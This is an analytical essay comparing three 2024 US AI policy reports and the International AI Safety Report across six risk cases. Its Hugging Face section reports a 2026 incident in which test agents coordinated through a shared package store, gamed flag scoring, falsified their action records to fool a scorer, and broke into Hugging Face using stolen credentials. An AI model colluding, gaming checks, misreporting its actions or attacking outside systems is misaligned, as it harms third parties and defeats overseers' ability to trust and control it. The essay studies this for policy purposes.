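| AI agents that break out of a test and attack an outside company | No exact place; Safeguarding Against AI Risks comes nearest | No exact place; accidental harm comes nearest | No place if the companies are American |
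| One firm or state that gains lasting dominance through AGI | National Security: define AGI, estimate its risks, then make policy | No place; competition policy is in an appendix | First recommendation: fund a race so that the United States gets there first |

The Commission does not discuss lending because a rejected loan application in the United States usually has nothing to do with China. The reasons for the other differences are less obvious.

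### Where the answers differ

Suppose a fake recording of a Senate candidate discussing a bribe appears three days before the vote. The senators had a heading that covered such a recording, regardless of who made it. The House task force would treat it as a question of authenticity, not as an election issue. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission would consider it only if the people behind it had links to China, like the group that targeted Taiwan's election in 2024. That group made a recording accusing William Lai, who won the presidency, of having been an informant in the 1980s.

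Sorting fakes by culprit doesn't help much in those three days, because investigators usually need longer than that to identify the culprit. AI may slow them down further. Nathan Beauchamp-Mustafaga, a researcher at RAND, told the commissioners that generative AI could make state-run influence campaigns cheaper, more convincing and harder to detect.

The biological weapon case does not fit neatly under any one of the senators' headings. Of their proposals, the voluntary guidance on testing comes closest to addressing a novice who uses a chatbot to help make such a weapon. The House task force discussed the threat in one place, alongside open models.

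How a military system is classified depends largely on whether it fires anything. Software might combine radar and satellite data and warn an admiral that an attack is probably under way and that he has four minutes to respond. Because this software is not a weapon, the senators' suggestion to write the Pentagon's autonomous weapons policy into law would not cover it. The House task force wanted "robust oversight" of the same policy and urged the Armed Services Committee to lead the hearings, according to The Washington Times (2024). The committee could ask about the admiral's software at those hearings, but the task force did not suggest that it do so.

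The Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also supported Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a Pentagon programme that links sensors and commanders across the armed services so they can act faster. The programme may be worth having, but the admiral would be using this sort of system. The commissioners came closest to describing the danger in their passage on hasty decisions in a crisis, but they made no recommendations about it.

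The three documents differ most on lasting dominance through AGI. Michael Kuiken, who proposed the Commission's AGI programme, told Axios (2025) that it was "critical for the United States to be the first mover". On that view, Chinese dominance is a danger but American dominance is a goal. A committee that estimated the risks of AGI, as the senators requested, could count an American monopoly among them.

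The winner could also be a company. Suppose one firm reaches AGI a year before its rivals, uses it for its own research and stays ahead permanently. The senators supported a report on federal laws that affect the ability of companies of all sizes to compete in AI. Such a report might help a start-up enter the market, but it would not restrain a firm that no longer had serious rivals. The House task force left competition policy for later, and the Commission's contracts could help one company build such a lead.

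### The break-in at Hugging Face

The agents' attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 fits poorly under all three documents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs the attack from about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

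On 8 July OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to exploit a particular software flaw and retrieve some hidden data, called a flag, as proof. Some tasks were unintentionally impossible because the flaw could not be exploited in the required way. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same store. An agent with an impossible task found that it could leave messages there by creating folders, and within hours more than 50 agents were using the store as a message board. Eventually about 1,200 agents used it, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

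The agents soon worked out how the test generated its flags, so they could get the right answers without doing the tasks. But they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject any flag they had obtained by cheating. They spent days trying to fool this check, which OpenAI had not built. One agent handed out jobs to hundreds of others. Some agents ended their own runs so that the rest could learn how the scorer reacted. Others found a way to make their records show a different command from the one they had run. About 7 percent of the records contained such falsifications, all of them small trials.

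On 11 July the effort spread to Hugging Face, and about 700 agents joined, mostly to learn more about the scorer. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026) described how one agent found login credentials and later designed a malicious dataset that made the company's server return unrelated files. Hundreds of agents were using the method within hours. Their written reasoning shows they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had detected and contained the intrusion, relying substantially on its own AI-based defences.

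The investigators had unusually good access, but OpenAI set the scope of their work and could remove information that was not public. They did not assess the company's safeguards or the full extent of the damage. They had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Their account is therefore better evidence of what the agents under investigation did than of why OpenAI failed to stop them.

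"Accidental use" is the closest of the available labels. Nobody at OpenAI wanted the attack, and ordinary mistakes, such as the impossible tasks and the shared store, made it possible. But people usually think of an accident as something breaking down, and these agents recruited help, divided up the work and tampered with evidence. An engineer who saw only an accident might repair the store and do nothing more. That would probably not be enough, since OpenAI has said that agents had been using unsanctioned message boards during training since May.

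Nobody intended the harm from the break-in, which rules out "misuse". The main federal hacking law also requires someone to knowingly or intentionally access a computer without permission. Under the House task force's novelty test, the break-in is a strong candidate for a new problem. It resembles the hypothetical case of the agent that defrauded pensioners to raise revenue, but it had a real victim. According to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, another of the task force's principles was to protect against AI risks and harms. That principle is broad enough to cover the break-in but too general to help a committee decide how to respond.

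The agents must have looked like an adversary to Hugging Face, whose staff had to stop them just as they would stop foreign hackers. But the Commission uses "adversary" to mean a rival state, and OpenAI is the kind of leading American company that the AGI programme would have paid. If a Chinese laboratory's agents had done the same thing, the commissioners could have classed it as a Chinese cyber operation. They might well have been wrong, because the agents could have acted without Beijing's orders or knowledge.

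The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* treats the break-in as an early sign of loss of control. That seems reasonable only with the word "early", because the agents acted against their operator's wishes but people contained them.

The senators' proposals on safeguarding would have only partly helped. Their proposed centre for sharing warnings could have told other companies what to look for. But their advice to withhold unsafe products applied to release, and most of the agents ran on an internal OpenAI model. The senators also preferred to judge a model by its capabilities, which leaves open how many copies to test. That number matters because Wijk and colleagues found that the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone.

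Rare behaviour is also easy to miss in a small test. If one agent in 10,000 would start a message board like this, a tester who watched 100 agents would have only about a 1 percent chance of seeing it. Among 20,000 agents, the chance that at least one does it is 1 − 0.9999²⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 86 percent.

### What a word count can show

Counting words is a crude but easily repeated way to check what a document covers. These figures are for all 31 pages of the roadmap, including the participant lists and forum summaries. They count each term as written, regardless of capitalization, and leave out related words.

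| Term | Times in the Senate roadmap |
|---|---|
| Artificial general intelligence | 1, plus 6 uses of "AGI" |
| Catastrophic | 1 |
| Existential | 1 |
| Alignment | 0 |
| Loss of control | 0 |
| Discrimination | 1, inside "antidiscrimination" |
| China | 4 |

The table has no figures for the House report or the Commission report because any figures would be guesses without a search of their full texts. Critics have offered partial counts, such as a single use of "catastrophic" in the House report, in a footnote, and a handful of references to AGI in the Commission's 793 pages. These critics were looking for gaps and may have counted differently.

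The low count for "discrimination" is misleading because the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group also wrote about disparate impact and harmful bias. One of the four uses of "China" is in a participant's job title. The senators referred to the Chinese Communist Party separately and often wrote "adversaries" instead. "Alignment" would have appeared at least once if the group had kept the original title of its eighth forum.

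"Catastrophic" and "existential" occur in the same sentence, in the summary of what participants said at that forum. The senators reported the disagreement over these risks but used neither word in their recommendations to committees.

### A scientific standard from the same year

It is fairer to judge the three documents by what scientists were telling governments in 2024 than by what nobody knew then. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) came out on 17 May 2024. Yoshua Bengio, who had attended the senators' eighth forum, led the work, and 75 experts contributed, including a panel nominated by 30 countries, the European Union and the United Nations. The senators could not have used the finished text because their roadmap had come out two days earlier, but the Commission had six months to read it and the House task force had seven.

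Bengio's group sorted the risks of general-purpose AI (AI that can do many kinds of tasks) into three classes. Later editions kept the classes but changed the risks in them.

| Class | Interim report, May 2024 | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals, disinformation, cyberattack, biological and other weapons | AI-made content and crime, manipulation, cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons |
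| Malfunctions | Products that users misunderstand, bias, loss of control | Unreliable systems, loss of control |
| Systemic risks | Job losses, unequal access to AI, dependence on a few systems, environmental damage, loss of privacy, copyright | Job losses, weaker human autonomy |

Most of the six cases fit these classes. A biased lending model is a malfunction if it uses general-purpose AI, while the faked recording and the chatbot that helps with a weapon are malicious use. The break-in is also a malfunction, but it does not fully meet the interim definition of loss of control, which requires that society can "no longer meaningfully constrain" AI systems even when they are clearly causing harm.

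The standard has gaps of its own. The experts left autonomous weapons to other international bodies, so the military case has no clear place. They also left out *narrow AI*, software built for one task or a few similar ones, which would exclude many of the lending models that banks already use. They discussed market concentration in AI, but mainly because many institutions could come to depend on the same few systems. That covers only part of the danger from a company or state that gains lasting power through AGI.

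Market concentration is still a useful test of the 2024 documents. Suppose hundreds of hospitals and banks use the same model, and an update makes it misread dates. Patients could miss appointments on the same morning that customers' payments fail, even though every hospital and bank tested the model when it bought it. The senators supported standards for AI in critical infrastructure, which might help, but did not mention the danger of so many institutions relying on one system. The House task force preferred to regulate by sector, which makes that danger harder to spot.

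Loss of control is the clearest omission by this standard. The experts gave it its own entry, next to bias, and none of the three American groups did. The experts broadly agreed that the AI of 2024 lacked the capabilities to cause it, but they disagreed about how plausible it was in the future, and they did not tell governments to treat it as an emergency.

The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), published that January, kept privacy, copyright and the environment and added a section on how open models affect the other risks. The interim version had not discussed open models in detail, so the House task force had gone further on that subject. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) then narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those at the frontier of what AI can do. It no longer covers bias, environmental impacts, privacy or copyright, according to a footnote. Its new entry on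 human autonomy is about people who trust AI too readily or lose the habit of thinking critically.

Much of what the senators and the House task force wrote, including their work on privacy, would fall outside the 2026 list. Bengio's group meant to complement other assessments of these harms, such as the work of a United Nations scientific panel, so their absence from the list does not mean they have become less serious.

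The 2026 report still considered existing systems unable to cause loss of control. It defined the term more strictly than its everyday sense, as AI operating outside anyone's control with "no clear path to regaining control". It covered evidence published before December 2025, so it could not have included the Hugging Face attack. But it had already warned that models were increasingly recognising tests and finding loopholes in them, which could hide dangerous abilities from testers.

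### What the documents left out

The six cases and the scientists' classes together give the following list. It includes subjects that an author mentioned but did nothing about.

| Document | Main omissions |
|---|---|
| Senate roadmap | Loss of control by name; many institutions depending on one system; AI that advises commanders without firing; AI's emissions and water use |
| House report | Chapters on elections, AGI and loss of control; a decision on competition policy; a test result that would justify limits on open models |
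| Commission report | Discrimination, job losses and copyright; action on AI help for weapons makers; weaknesses in American military AI; conditions for keeping AGI under control |
| All three | A plan for AI that escapes its developer's control before release; a proposal to agree limits on AGI with China; protection against an American company or government that gains lasting dominance |

Some of these omissions matter more than others. The roadmap covers the electricity that data centres use, so a committee could easily add the water they use. A plan for escaped AI would require new powers over developers, and Congress would first have to decide which agency should hold them.

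### Mandates and the need for agreement

A report may omit a subject because its authors had no mandate to discuss it or failed to agree, so the omission doesn't prove that they thought the risk was small.

The Commission's narrow mandate excuses most of its omissions, but not its failure to set conditions on AGI. The commissioners chose to recommend an AGI programme to Congress, and they could also have recommended a way to stop it. Their chapter includes a box on talks with China about AI safety, so they evidently considered safety part of their subject when another government was involved.

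The senators had set their own task, so only the need for agreement could excuse what they left out. That need probably explains why they proposed no rule on loss of control, since the experts at their eighth forum disagreed widely about catastrophic risk. But those experts did agree that the risks of highly capable AI needed more research, including standard baselines for assessing them. The senators encouraged research into risks and work on standard tests, but gave no budget figure for either. When experts at another forum agreed on a sum for AI research in general, the roadmap included it. Disagreement does not explain why the roadmap gave a figure for general research but none for the work on risks and tests.

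Agreement was hardest for the House task force. DLA Piper's *House AI Task Force unveils report with focus on sectoral regulatory framework* (2024) describes the report as "consensus-driven". Suppose each member has a 5 percent chance of refusing to accept a particular passage. If members decide independently, the chance that they all accept it is 0.95⁴, or 81 percent, for a group of four like the senators', and 0.95²⁴, or 29 percent, for the task force's 24 members. Real members of the same party often object together, which would narrow the gap, but a larger group still has more members who might reject a passage.

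However, besides failing to agree, the task force gave a written reason for putting some risks behind others, which was that it gave priority to demonstrable harm. Its brief excluded no kind of risk. Someone could accept this judgement about evidence and still believe that the eventual harm from the lower-priority risks might be enormous.

The interim report covers loss of control even though its 75 contributors disagreed about it. It describes the possibility and records the dispute. The contributors' job was easier than the House task force's in one respect, because they made no policy recommendations, so nobody had to vote for a licence or a fine. Still, the task force could have written a similar chapter explaining what its members disagreed about and what evidence might settle it.

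A limited mandate does little harm if another body covers what it leaves out. The Commission could safely ignore biased lending because the senators and the House task force were both working on it. No such division of labour existed for loss of control, and a member of Congress who read all three documents would not have learned which committee was responsible for it.
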